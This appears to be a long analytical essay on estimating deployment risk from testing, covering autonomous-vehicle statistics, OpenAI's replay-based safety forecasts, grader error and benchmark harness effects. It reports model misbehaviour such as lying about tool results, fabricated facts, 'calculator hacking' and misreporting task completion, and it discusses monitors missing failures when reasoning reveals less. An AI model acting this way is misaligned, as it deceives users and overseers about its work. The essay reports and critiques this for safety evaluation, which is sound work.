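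Zhao, Robu and colleagues (2019), in *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing*, fitted models of improving software reliability to 51 months of Waymo's test data and found them useful for planning further tests. Such models are much less useful for deciding whether a car is safe today, because any single update can make it worse even if most updates have made it better. The models' forecasts will then be too optimistic until the new failures start to appear.

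The figures in the table also apply to an unchanged car that moves to a new city, if the assessor is equally sure that the new city is no more dangerous. Sometimes the assessor also knows how the cities differ, such as how much more often it snows in the new one. Bishop and Povyakalo (2017), in *Deriving a frequentist conservative confidence bound for probability of failure per demand*, show how to calculate a confidence bound despite this kind of mismatch between the test profile and the operational profile. Their method is for protection systems, which act only on demand.

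With no failures in the tests, one can derive a bound of this kind in a few lines. In the earlier notation, p(s) and q(s) are the frequencies of situation s in use and in the tests, and f(s) is its failure rate. A clean record of n tests tells us, with 95% confidence, that the sum of n × q(s) × f(s) is at most about 3. It doesn't tell us how the failures divide among situations. The worst possibility is that they all belong to the situation that the tests underrepresent most, which gives

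upper bound on deployment risk ≈ (3/n) × the largest value of p(s)/q(s)

If snow made up 5% of the test miles but makes up 20% of the miles in the new city, the largest ratio of deployment share to test share is 4. The 275 million test miles without a death then support a bound of only about 4.4 deaths per 100 million miles. Restoring the bound of 1.09 would take 1.1 billion miles with the old mix, though adding more snow to the tests would require fewer miles. Reweighting the results can't help, because a weighted sum of zeros is still zero. If the tests included no snow, they would provide no evidence about a fifth of the driving in the new city.

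### Miles that resemble each other

A fleet that drives the same suburb every sunny afternoon collects many miles that are nearly alike. If the car copes with one of them, it will probably cope with the next, so the next mile adds less evidence than the 3/n rule assumes.

In *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments*, Salako and Zhao (2022) use a model with two parameters, the overall probability of failure and the probability that one failure follows another. In the extreme case, every test has the same outcome as the first. A system that fails on 1 demand in 10,000 then has a 99.99% chance of passing every test, whether there are a hundred or a hundred million.

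Real tests are rarely that alike, but even a small doubt about their independence matters. Salako and Zhao took a target of 1 failure in 10,000 demands, which assessors had used for a safety system at the Sizewell B nuclear power station in England. They assigned a 5% prior probability to successes clustering together. As the clean tests accumulated, the conservative confidence in meeting the target rose, peaked and then fell towards zero. An extremely long run of successes begins to suggest that the tests are too easy or that the software checking them misses failures. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) extends the approach to assessors who can state only partial beliefs about the failure rate.

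The decline towards zero occurs because the assessor cannot rule out near-perfect correlation. A developer can help the assessor rule this out by varying the routes, weather and traffic, and by checking that the test equipment would have caught any failure.

### Disengagements

Because deaths are so rare, analysts have usually counted a more frequent event, the disengagement, in which a human takes over from the automated system. Companies testing on public roads had to report disengagements, so there was plenty of data, and the rate per mile generally fell over time.

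Zhao and colleagues argue that the disengagement rate does not measure safety. A nervous driver may take over when the car was about to do the right thing, or because the ride was uncomfortable. But if neither the car nor the driver spots a danger and nothing happens, nobody records it. These errors probably change as the car improves, which makes them harder to correct for. A driver who comes to trust the car pays less attention and is slower to intervene, so the disengagement rate can fall partly because drivers are missing more dangers. A company that expects the public to judge it by disengagements also has a reason to reduce them in ways that don't improve safety.

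Engineers can still study disengagements as near misses and fix what went wrong, but it is a mistake to treat the disengagement rate as a substitute for the crash rate.

### Failures recorded without their type

A log can include every failure but omit important information, such as the type of failure. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) considers a monitor that checks each manoeuvre the driving software proposes and either allows it or intervenes, for instance by switching to a safe stop. The monitor can fail by intervening needlessly or by missing a danger. An assessor with a detailed log can see how many failures of each type occurred, but a coarse log gives only the total.

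Let u be the probability of a needless intervention on any one check and m the probability of a missed danger. If n checks produce j needless interventions and k missed dangers, the two logs have these likelihoods:

detailed log: u^j × m^k × (1 − u − m)^(n − j − k)

coarse log: (u + m)^(j + k) × (1 − u − m)^(n − j − k)

The coarse log depends only on the sum u + m, so it contains no information about how the failures divide between the two types.

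The model assumes that checks are independent and that the software and driving conditions (for example, dry daytime city driving within one range of speeds) stay fixed. It also assumes that someone can establish what the monitor should have done each time. That is difficult after an intervention, because a car that brakes and comes to no harm might have been fine without braking, so an analyst has to reconstruct what would have happened.

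In the main example, the assessor is 90% confident beforehand that the monitor fails on fewer than about 1 in 9 billion checks. The type of log makes no difference until a failure occurs. Suppose the monitor completes about 900 billion checks without a failure, enough for 95% confidence in a slightly weaker bound, and then fails once. Restoring 95% confidence takes about 10 billion more failure-free checks with the coarse log and about 10 trillion with the detailed log.

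Even that figure depends on the belief that neither type of failure is rarer than 1 in 10^15 checks. If the assessor can defend only a minimum rate for the two types combined, the confidence drops to zero after one failure, and no number of clean checks can restore it, because the assessor can't rule out that good monitors never make this type of mistake. If they never do, a monitor that has made one isn't good, and later successes can't change that. With the coarse log, the failure might have been of the other type, so the monitor could still be good.

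An analysis can use the worst prior consistent with the stated beliefs and still be far too optimistic, because that prior is the worst only for the data the analysis was given. When logs are coarse, Salako and Muhammad propose repeating the analysis for every possible division of the failures and keeping the lowest answer. Two failures, for example, could be two needless interventions, two missed dangers, or one of each.

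The factor of a thousand shouldn't be applied to other systems. Salako and Muhammad chose their targets for illustration and did not link the checks to miles or crashes. They also leave out mislabelled failures and uncertain counts, both of which seem likely in practice. Still, a developer that keeps a less detailed log can end up with a better-looking number, so a reviewer should find out what the log omits before accepting any bound based on it.

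### Staged scenarios instead of miles

Most miles are uneventful, and driving on public roads is a slow and dangerous way to find out whether a car will stop for a child who runs out from between parked cars. Developers can instead stage the event in a simulator or on a test track, and vary the speed, light and distance as often as they like. Zhao, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues (2025), in *On the Need for a Statistical Foundation in Scenario-Based Testing*, report that the industry largely prefers this approach because accumulating miles is costly and risky. It is a good way to find faults, since the tests target the situations where failure seems most likely.

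The statistical objection to staged scenarios is that they occur at very different rates in testing and on the road, so a car that passes 98% of them may be safe or dangerous depending on how often drivers meet the other 2%. Completing a list of scenarios doesn't show how much risk remains either, so it gives no principled point at which to stop testing. The advantage of staged scenarios in finding faults also depends on how often those faults would cause failures in use. Zhao and colleagues cite an old study of large IBM systems in which more than 60% of the faults would each show up about once in 5,000 years of operation. Fixing even many such faults does little for safety.

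Their model compares the two approaches when a car has one fault, which engineers will fix if testing reveals it. An invented example has 100 kinds of scenario and 10,000 tests. The fault affects only one kind of scenario and causes a failure in 1% of those cases.

| share of driving that this kind makes up | chance of finding the fault with 100 tests of each kind | chance with 10,000 tests drawn as they occur in traffic |
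|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 63% | 10% |
| 20% | 63% | almost 100% |

Staging works better than ordinary driving when the kind of scenario is rarer than 1 in 100, and worse when it is more common. But missing the fault in the second row leaves 200 times as much risk on the road as missing the fault in the first.

Scenario tests can support an estimate of risk if the developer also knows how often each scenario occurs. *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (2026) models these frequencies, uses them to reweight existing tests, and calculates how many tests are enough. If a car's true failure rate is about half the permitted rate, the required number of tests is roughly 7.7 divided by the permitted rate. That is fewer than 800 tests for a limit of 1 near miss in 100 scenarios, but about 700 million for a limit as low as the human death rate per mile. Developers can reduce these numbers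 by sampling dangerous scenarios more often and correcting for this afterwards, if they know how much they changed each scenario's probability.

Zhao and colleagues propose comparing a simulator with a limited set of real drives before relying on it. In their worked example, 17 of 500 real drives (3.4%) produce a near miss, against 2.25% in simulation. The gap is too large for their criterion, which requires 95% confidence that the two estimates lie within 2 percentage points of each other. After improvements, the simulator gives 2.9% and passes. The developer then runs 50,000 simulated drives and gets 2.83%, with an interval of about 2.7% to 3.0%. That interval covers only the uncertainty about the simulator's rate. The 500 real drives are compatible with a rate on the road of anything from about 1.8% to 5%, and more simulation will not narrow that range. The check is even weaker for deaths,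 because 500 real drives would almost certainly include none, so a simulator in which nobody ever died would pass.

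## Past conversations in place of future use

Chatbot developers can collect realistic test situations more easily than carmakers can, because they already have records of what people typed to the previous model. They can give a new model those conversations before release and see how it replies. OpenAI has turned this idea into a forecasting method and compared some of the forecasts with the rates it measured after release.

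### Why difficult prompts say little about frequency

Many safety tests for language models consist of prompts written or chosen because they were likely to cause trouble. OpenAI, for instance, collects real conversations in which earlier models answered badly, and calls them challenging prompts. It publishes the test results in system cards, the safety reports that accompany its models. In the *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026), OpenAI warns that the error rates are "not representative of average production traffic".

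Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (June 2026), give both kinds of rate for GPT-5.4:

| disallowed content | failures on challenging prompts | failures per 100,000 replies in use |
|---|---|---|
| harassment | 21.0% | 63.4 |
| graphic violence | 16.9% | 13.7 |
| sexual content | 6.7% | 110.2 |
| help with non-violent wrongdoing | 0.0% | 11.4 |

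On the challenging prompts, harassment was three times as common as sexual content, but in use it was a little over half as common. No single conversion factor would turn the test rates into real ones, because the failure rate on challenging prompts was about 60 times the real rate for sexual content and more than 1,200 times for graphic violence. In the last row, the model passed every test but still failed 11 times in 100,000 replies in use.

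In the notation used earlier, collecting difficult prompts makes q(s) high wherever f(s) is high. Reweighting could correct this if someone knew how often each kind of prompt comes up in use, but a collection of hard cases doesn't contain that information. Invented prompts may have no counterpart in real traffic. Prompts that earlier models failed on reflect those models' weaknesses, and a new model may have different ones.

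Williams and colleagues tried to turn the test scores into frequencies. For each category, they fitted a line to data from three earlier models, relating test score to real failure rate on logarithmic scales, and used it to predict GPT-5.4's rate. A line has two unknowns, so three points leave very little to check it against. For non-violent wrongdoing, the line predicted 0.7 failures per 100,000, but the actual rate was 11.4.

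Difficult prompts are still the right way to test how a model responds to a dangerous request that hardly anyone makes, but developers can't use them to estimate how often people will make it.

### How the replay works

Williams and colleagues call their alternative deployment simulation. It has five steps:

1. Pick user messages at random from recent conversations with the current model. Keep everything that came before each message and discard everything after it.
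2. Have the new model write the next reply, in an environment as close as possible to the live product.
3. Search the new replies automatically for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody has listed yet, and add any to the list.
4. Have a grader label each reply for every category on the list. The share of replies it labels as failures is the forecast. Freeze the forecast and the grader's instructions.
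5. After release, run the same grader on the replies the new model gives to real users, and compare the rates with the forecast.

The retailer from the earlier example could do this with last month's customer chats. It would cut each chat at a random point, remove the old agent's reply and let the new agent answer instead. Gift-card orders and long disputes would then turn up in the test about as often as they did last month, so nobody would need to estimate their frequencies. The retailer would still assume that next month's customers resemble last month's, but it could check this as the new chats come in.

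It would also have to convert units, because the method gives a failure rate per reply, whereas the retailer's limit is 5 wrong refunds per 1,000 sessions. If a typical session has ten replies, each with the same small chance of a wrong refund, the limit is about 0.5 per 1,000 replies.

OpenAI's study used about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026, with personal identifiers removed. The conversations were with the "Thinking" versions of GPT-5, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, which reason before they answer. The researchers used conversations with each of the first three releases to forecast failures in the next one. They tracked 20 categories of failure, with GPT-5 Thinking as the grader. Eleven categories covered disallowed or harmful content, and most of the others covered forms of deception, such as inventing the results of a search.

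### Forecasting the direction of change

A developer about to release a model wants to know whether each kind of failure will become more or less common. Williams and colleagues compared how well the replay and challenging prompts predict this, using the nine content categories that both methods cover. In 13 cases, the real rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5 from one release to the next. The replay correctly predicted the direction of the change in 12 of them, and the challenging prompts did so in 7.

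This result is good but fragile. Only 4 of the 13 cases come from the blinded forecast for GPT-5.4. The rest come from GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, which the researchers analysed after the fact. The forum announcement, also titled *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, attributes the whole 92% to the GPT-5.4 study. Three of the six misses by the challenging prompts were in extremism, a category where every model passed every test and the researchers counted the tie as a miss.

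The replay's successes on extremism were close to luck. Its forecasts were all between 0.7 and 1.9 per 100,000, so in a run of about 200,000 replies, the difference between "up" and "down" was roughly one flagged reply. Excluding extremism, the replay scores 9 out of 10 and the challenging prompts score 7 out of 10. The replay is probably better, but ten cases are too few to establish that.

When rates changed by less than a factor of 1.5, the replay got the direction right in 8 of 14 cases and the challenging prompts in 9, so neither did much better than chance. Small changes matter less, but before release a developer knows only how large a change the replay predicts, not how large the actual change will be. By the published, rounded figures, the replay predicted a change of at least a factor of 1.5 in 12 of the 27 cases, and it got the direction right in 10 of those. In one of the two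 errors, it predicted that help with violent wrongdoing would fall by more than half in GPT-5.2, but it rose by about a quarter.

### Forecasting the rate itself

The replay can also be used to forecast how often each failure will occur. According to OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), the typical forecast was off by a factor of 1.5, so a true rate of 10 per 100,000 might be forecast as 15 or 6.7. The largest errors were roughly ten times as big. Across 60 forecasts, predicted and actual rates had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale.

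That correlation is less impressive than it looks, because some failures are hundreds of times more common than others and most stay about as common from one model to the next. Predicting that each failure will occur at the previous model's rate would probably produce a high correlation too. The researchers therefore preregistered a test against this rule, filing their predictions and scoring method before they saw the results.

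The replay failed the test. It beat the old rate in 11 of 20 categories, but its average score was slightly worse. The p-value was 0.66, which means that if the two methods were equally good, a result at least this favourable to the replay would occur about two times in three.

A few categories decided the outcome. All rates are per 100,000 replies:

| failure | GPT-5.2, actual | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, actual |
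|---|---|---|---|
| lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| harassment | 56.0 | 36.5 | 63.4 |
| fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

Lying about tools (first row), which covers invented or misreported tool results, became three times as common, and the replay forecast the new rate almost exactly. The worst miss in the study was calculator hacking (last row), in which the model uses the browser tool as a calculator while behaving as though it had run a search. The replay forecast 1.7 cases per 100,000, and the actual rate was 21 times higher. Repeating the old rate would have been wrong by a factor of about three.

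The scoring rule penalises a forecast according to how improbable it makes the observed number of failures, so common failures count for much more than rare ones. The replay's loss on fabricated facts cancelled its gain on lying about tools, and calculator hacking left the replay worse on average. Without fabricated facts on the list, the replay would have scored better on average than the old rates. The test does not support the claim that the replay beats the old rates, but it is also only weak evidence that the replay is worse.

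Williams and colleagues point out that the replay had a smaller error than repeating the old rate in 8 of the 11 categories whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5, and in only 3 of the other 9. This is partly a result of how the categories were divided, because repeating the old rate gives an error exactly as large as the change, so selecting the large changes selects the cases in which that rule did badly. Still, repeating the old rate can never warn a developer of a change, which is what a developer wants from a test. But a developer who relied on the replay before releasing GPT-5.4 would have got an excellent warning about tools and been falsely reassured about calculator hacking.

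### How blind the forecast was

The researchers registered their GPT-5.4 forecasts on 6 March 2026. After the model's release they made the replay more realistic, and on 20 April they registered new forecasts. They first looked at the outcomes on 21 April. They then found two mistakes in the figures they had registered for the rival methods. One was in the calculation for challenging prompts. The other was a copying error that put GPT-5.2's rate of fabricated facts at 74 per 100,000 instead of 267.7, which had made the old rates look like a worse guide than they were.

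The p-values changed a good deal along the way:

| version of the forecast | replay against old rates | replay against challenging prompts |
|---|---|---|
| 6 March | 0.64 | 0.13 |
| 20 April, outcomes still unseen | 0.20 | 0.006 |
| final, after corrections | 0.66 | 0.047 |

The p-value for the final comparison with challenging prompts is just below the usual threshold of 0.05, but Williams and colleagues say this should not count as confirmation because they made the corrections after seeing the outcomes. Only the March forecasts could have informed a release decision, and they were not convincingly better than either alternative.

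There is a small problem even with the March date, which the paper places before the release. The system card is dated 5 March, and the measurement period, which was to start seven days after release, began on 12 March. Time zones may explain the discrepancy, and no outcomes existed yet in any case. The researchers deserve credit for publishing all three versions, since a reader who saw only the April figures would have thought much better of the method.

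### Conversations the replay leaves out

OpenAI included only chats from people who let the company use their data to improve its models. It left out Temporary Chats, Codex (its coding agent), and data from its employees, ChatGPT Enterprise customers, and developers using the API. It also left out conversations with attached files, for technical reasons.

People may well behave differently in the chats they keep out of the data. Someone with an embarrassing or illegal request has good reason to use a Temporary Chat. The comparison after release can't show such a difference, because the researchers excluded the same kinds of chats from the traffic they checked the forecasts against. An accurate forecast for this part of ChatGPT's traffic is also weak evidence of how the same model will behave in a product that another company builds on it.

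The replay also stops after one reply. All the earlier replies come from the old model, and the user never reacts to the new one. Suppose the retailer's new agent tends to promise a refund early in a chat and then pay it twenty messages later because of that promise. When the later message is replayed, the new agent has no promise to honour, because the old agent never made one. Replaying an early message might show the promise, but the replay would end before the payment.

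Williams and colleagues report that simulating several turns didn't meaningfully improve their estimates in preliminary experiments. This is plausible for ordinary chat, where many conversations are short. It is less reassuring for agents on long tasks, where early mistakes have more time to compound.

### Where the errors came from

A forecast of this kind can go wrong because the new model's users bring different conversations, or because the replay environment differs from the live product. The researchers separated these causes with one extra run. After release, they took conversations that real users had with GPT-5.4 and had GPT-5.4 answer them again in the replay environment. They could then split the total error in two:

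forecast ÷ actual rate = (forecast ÷ rerun rate) × (rerun rate ÷ actual rate)

The forecast and the rerun use the same model and environment but different conversations, so their ratio shows the effect of changed traffic. The rerun and the actual rate involve the same model and traffic, so their ratio shows the effect of the environment. The two errors can partly cancel, for example when changed traffic raises the forecast and a poor environment lowers it.

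The largest errors came mainly from the replay environment rather than from changes in what users asked. With a perfect environment, the worst forecast would still have been off by a factor of about 2.5. The forecast for calculator hacking was off by a factor of 21, so the environment must account for a factor of at least 8 there. The researchers suspect that the main cause was a difference between the software that ran the model in the replay and the software ChatGPT used, and they say they have since fixed it. Tools such as web search are harder to reproduce, because a search can return something different on the day of the replay.

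If the diagnosis is right, engineers can remove much of the error. But the diagnosis comes from a period when one product changed in small steps, and changes in traffic could matter far more after a larger step. Even within a single release, failure rates drifted from week to week, and in the typical category they drifted more than they changed from one model to the next. Changes to the model's standing instructions may explain some of this drift. The researchers concluded that they should probably have sampled only the most recent conversations instead of the whole period.

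A developer can check the environment before release by having the current model replay its own past conversations. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) reports doing this with GPT-5.5. The replayed rates were typically within a factor of 1.2 of the real rates for disallowed content and 1.5 for deceptive behaviour. Several of the errors for deceptive behaviour were too large to be due to chance.

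OpenAI then compared replays of the same conversations by GPT-5.6 Sol, the largest of the new models, and GPT-5.5. If the environment halves the measured rate for both models, the ratio between them is still correct. The comparison predicted that Sol would produce about as much disallowed content overall as GPT-5.5, with sexual content rising from 0.05% to 0.07% of replies. This assumes that the environment distorts both models' rates equally, which may not be true for a failure that only the new model has. OpenAI also counted a change as significant if chance would produce one that large less than 10% of the time, and did not correct for testing many categories. With ten categories and no real changes, this threshold would still produce about one "significant" change on average.

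The system card should also have shown how well the earlier forecasts for GPT-5.5 had turned out. OpenAI says it could not validate them fairly because it had changed the replay too much. Improving the replay was sensible, but the fifth step of the method depends on measuring the same way before and after. A developer that improves its tools has to keep the old ones working for one more run to check its earlier forecasts.

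### A public substitute for private logs

Outside auditors cannot replay ChatGPT's private conversations, but they can use public ones. Zhao, Ren and colleagues (2024) gave people free access to ChatGPT in return for permission to collect their chats, and published a million of them as the WildChat dataset. Williams and colleagues had three of their models write a new final reply for each of 100,000 of these conversations, and compared the failure rates of those replies with the rates in real use.

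Forecasts from WildChat were off by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 for forecasts from OpenAI's own recent logs. If a failure's true rate is 20 in 100,000 replies, an error of average size would put the WildChat estimate at about 8 or 49, and the estimate from OpenAI's logs at about 11 or 35. Forecasts from WildChat were also right about which of two models was better 63.9% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. An auditor could use WildChat for a rough check, but not to show that a model meets a tight limit.

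Replaying old chats can expose a failure that is new to the model, so long as ordinary requests are enough to trigger it. A companion post, *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026), reports that GPT-5.1 showed calculator hacking on WildChat at about the rate it had shown in real use, even though users wrote those prompts in 2023 and 2024 for models released long before GPT-5.1.

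WildChat is a poorer guide to how agents behave. About two thirds of the sampled conversations had no more than two user messages, and 3% consisted of a single greeting. Sheahan and Carroll found that errors were about 37 times larger in the six categories most closely tied to agents' work, such as misreporting whether a task is complete. That figure is hard to reconcile with their average error of 3.6 times across all the misalignment categories, unless they averaged in different ways, so the finding that errors were larger is more trustworthy than the exact figure.

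Auditors also usually can't see a model's private reasoning, which the grader for deceptive behaviour normally reads. In the main study, hiding it raised the average error in those categories from a factor of 2.5 to a factor of 3.1, a difference that could be due to chance. Sheahan and Carroll found that hiding the reasoning did the most harm when judging whether a model had concealed its uncertainty, which makes sense because a confident reply looks the same whether or not the model had doubts.

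The main difficulty is that only OpenAI could calculate these errors, because only OpenAI has the real rates. The WildChat conversations also began as conversations with ChatGPT. An auditor who applies the method to another company's model has no good reason to assume the same margin of error until that company makes a similar comparison.

### When the grader is wrong

Every rate so far, including the "actual" ones, comes from counting a grader's labels. This matters a lot when failures are rare, because the grader then has far more chances to raise a false alarm than to catch a real failure.

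Suppose a model fails in 10 of every 100,000 replies. The grader catches 90% of real failures (its sensitivity) and wrongly flags 50 of every 100,000 acceptable replies (its false-positive rate). It reports 9 real failures and about 50 false alarms, or 59 per 100,000, nearly six times the true rate. If the true rate doubles to 20, the grader reports 18 real failures and about 50 false alarms, or 68 per 100,000, an increase of only about 15%.

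Epidemiologists have the same problem when they estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test. They use the Rogan–Gladen correction, which works backwards from the reported rate:

reported rate = sensitivity × true rate + false-positive rate × (1 − true rate)

true rate = (reported rate − false-positive rate) ÷ (sensitivity − false-positive rate)

Here the correction gives (0.00059 − 0.00050) ÷ (0.9 − 0.0005), or about 10 per 100,000, which is correct.

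The correction is easy to calculate, but its inputs are hard to measure. If the developer believes the false-positive rate is 45 per 100,000 instead of 50, the corrected failure rate is 15.6 per 100,000. At 55 it is 4.4, and at 60 it is negative. To measure a false-positive rate of 50 per 100,000 to within 5, with 95% confidence, people would have to check about 770,000 acceptable replies.

Having people check only the replies that the grader flagged takes much less work. In the example, they would check 59 of every 100,000 replies, find 9 real failures and divide by the grader's sensitivity, 0.9, to allow for the failures it missed. The developer still has to measure that sensitivity, and the result depends on which failures it uses. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) describes a monitor for coding agents that recognised 97.6% of serious cases in a set of 21 real transcripts. On 63 borderline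 transcripts, it rated only 69% as serious.

False alarms are common enough to change published results. GPT-5.5 scored worse than GPT-5.4 on challenging prompts about hate, and OpenAI traced this to users asking the model to translate hateful text, which OpenAI's policies allow. The company also suspected that removing personal details from conversations caused the grader to wrongly flag facts as fabricated, possibly more often for one model than for the other. Even a comparison between two models can be wrong if the grader's false-positive rate differs between them.

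Comparing the forecast with the rate after release would not reveal any of this, because OpenAI uses the same grader for both. In the example, a forecast of 59 followed by a measured rate of 59 would look perfect, although only 9 of the 59 flagged replies are failures. The comparison is a useful test of whether the replay predicts what the grader will flag later, but it can't detect a consistent error in the grader.

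A poor grader can even make a forecast look more accurate than it is. Suppose the developer forecasts 59, the true rate then doubles, and the grader reports 68. The forecast appears to be off by a factor of 1.15, although the true rate changed by a factor of 2. With this grader, the true rate would have to more than quadruple before the reported rate rose by half. We can't tell how much this affects OpenAI's results without the error rates of its 20 graders, but the true errors could be larger than the typical reported error of 1.5 times.

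The grader can also become less sensitive as models change. Suppose the new model fails twice as often as the old one, but its reasoning reveals less, so the grader catches only 45% of its failures. The grader then reports 9 real failures and 50 false alarms, the same as for the old model. OpenAI reported in September 2026 that GPT-6 Astra's monitorability (how well a monitor can infer a model's behaviour from its reasoning) was lower than GPT-5.6 Sol's. For categories that depend on reading the model's reasoning, a lower reported rate might therefore mean that the model behaves better or only that its reasoning reveals less. To tell which, people would have to check samples from both models, including replies that the grader passed.

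### Failures that past conversations cannot show

Replaying more conversations uncovers rarer failures, but some remain too rare to measure. OpenAI says its study could not be expected to measure anything rarer than 1 in 200,000 messages. By the 3/n rule, finding no failures in 200,000 replies rules out only rates above 1.5 per 100,000.

Williams and colleagues give the example of a catastrophic failure that happens once in 10 million conversations. A replay of a million conversations has about a 10% chance of including one, unless the developer deliberately samples more of the risky conversations and corrects for that afterwards. Yet a service with 100 million conversations a day would produce ten such failures in that time.

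Another difficulty is that the grader only labels failures on its list, so it misses any that nobody has thought of. The automated search in step three is meant to catch those. When the researchers ran it on a replay of GPT-5.1, it found calculator hacking, which OpenAI had otherwise discovered only after release. They know of no other new kind of misalignment in the ChatGPT traffic from these releases, so they could test the search on only this one case.

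They also searched about 700,000 real conversations with GPT-5.4, found no new kind of misbehaviour, and concluded that none occurs more often than about 3 times in 100,000 replies. A failure at that rate would occur about 20 times in the sample, and very probably at least 10 times, so the conclusion assumes that the search never misses a failure that occurs 10 times or more. One success at finding a fairly common failure is weak support for such a strong assumption, particularly for misbehaviour that a model would have some reason to hide.

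The most serious gap in past conversations is that they don't cover new abilities. If the retailer's old chat system didn't accept photographs, its logs contain no photograph sessions to replay. The same problem arises when a new model becomes good enough at a task that people start trusting it to do it. Nobody asked the previous model to do that task, so no past conversation shows how the new one might fail.

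The four releases in OpenAI's study were similar products with similar users, and Williams and colleagues warn against treating their results as evidence that the method would still work after a sudden change in what a model can do. A retailer that adds photographs could replay its old chats to check that nothing else has got worse. It would need new tests for the photographs, or a small trial with real customers in which staff approve every refund.

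## The tested configuration in place of the deployed system

Two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed, one in Indonesia in October 2018 and the other in Ethiopia in March 2019, killing everyone on board. In both accidents, a flight-control function called MCAS, which pushes the nose down by moving the horizontal stabiliser on the tail, activated when it should not have. Boeing had analysed this hazard before the aircraft entered service, but the analysis no longer matched the aircraft that airlines were flying or how their pilots would respond.

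The change in the aircraft was to how far MCAS could move the stabiliser in one activation. According to widely reported figures, the original safety assessment put the limit at 0.6 degrees, while the delivered aircraft allowed 2.5 degrees. Even if the assessment was right that a crew could correct a movement of 0.6 degrees, that would be weak evidence that they could correct one of 2.5 degrees, because a larger movement leaves less time to recognise the problem and counter it.

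The assumptions about pilots failed too. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) was concerned that the accident crews had not responded as Boeing's hazard assessments assumed. According to AirlineRatings' *NTSB says MAX certification underestimated pilot experience*, the Lion Air pilots in Indonesia did not use the expected procedures, although the crew of an earlier flight on the same plane had done so in similar circumstances. The Ethiopian pilots switched the system off, but switched it back on when the plane's speed prevented them from trimming it by hand. The board's chairman, Robert Sumwalt, quoted by the Flight Safety Foundation, pointed out that the pilots faced several alarms and alerts at once. The NTSB left the crews' actions to the accident investigators and criticized the assumptions. It noted that guidance from the Federal Aviation Administration, the US regulator,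 allowed such assumptions without clear direction on multiple alerts.

A safety analysis that is correct for one configuration can mislead anyone who applies it to another. Doing so assumes that the differences between the two don't matter, and somebody has to check that assumption each time the system changes.

### What can differ in an AI system

AI developers change their systems far more often than aircraft makers do, and they usually have to start testing before the final configuration exists. The effect on the measured risk depends on which part differs:

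| part of the configuration | common difference in the test | usual effect on the estimate of risk |
|---|---|---|
| model version | an earlier version | understates ability; may overstate bad conduct that later training reduces |
| instructions | wording that users and the product won't share | can go either way |
| tools | fewer tools, or imitations | understates ability; hides errors that real tools provoke |
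| memory | the model loses its earlier reasoning | understates ability |
| safeguards | switched off | overstates risk from the released product |
| computing budget | a low limit | understates ability |
| surroundings | no defenders, tidy data | overstates an attacker's success; understates an ordinary agent's errors |

Understating a model's ability matters most in an inability argument, because any test setting that handicaps the model makes the result more reassuring. But handicapping the refund agent in testing would probably cause more mistakes and make it look worse than it is.

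Even a model's name does not reliably identify its version. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tested two checkpoints, or saved versions, of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview on simulated attacks against computer networks. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that the first checkpoint completed one simulation, The Last Ones, in 3 of 10 attempts and could not complete another, Cooling Tower. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* (2026) reports that the newer checkpoint completed The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts and Cooling Tower in 3 of 10.

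If the two checkpoints were equally good at The Last Ones, chance would produce a rise at least that large nearly one time in five. The result on Cooling Tower is harder to dismiss in a safety case. A claim that Mythos Preview could not complete that range would have been out of date within weeks, even though the model's name had not changed.

### One model with two scores

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of puzzle games whose rules and goals the player has to work out. In September 2026 its maintainers tested GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's flagship model, with two harnesses. A harness is the software that feeds a model its input, carries out its actions and controls what stays in its memory. According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, the model scored 62.7% with one harness and 99.9% with the other. ARC Prize published both results on the same day.

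With the Standard harness, Astra could carry forward only the notes it wrote. The Provider Adapter harness also preserved the model's private reasoning between requests and used compaction, which condenses a long history so that the model can keep working from it.

The two headline scores also came from different settings for how much the model reasons before it acts. That difference doesn't explain the gap, as the results at matching settings show:

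| reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| high | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| none | 35.2% | 96.7% |

Astra scored 34 percentage points higher with the Provider Adapter and reasoning effort set to none than with the Standard harness and effort set to maximum. The first run also cost less, at about $23,000 compared with $26,000.

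OpenAI had already examined the effect of memory on an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that the official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every action and dropped the oldest messages once the history passed 175,000 characters. The model therefore had to keep working out the game afresh while losing its record of earlier moves. Keeping the reasoning and turning on compaction raised its score on the public games from 13.3% to 38.3%. OpenAI had an obvious interest in a higher score, but ARC Prize's own results for Astra support the same conclusion.

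ARC Prize uses the Standard harness to compare models from different companies on equal terms, and the Provider Adapter to see what a model can do with the features its maker designed for it. A safety case needs the second kind of result, because OpenAI uses both memory settings in ChatGPT and Codex. If the games measured a dangerous ability, and the developer had promised extra precautions for any model scoring above 70%, the developer would not have had to apply them to Astra based on its Standard harness score. Users would have received a system that could score close to 100%.

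The gap may be much smaller on tasks that don't require a model to learn over hundreds of moves.

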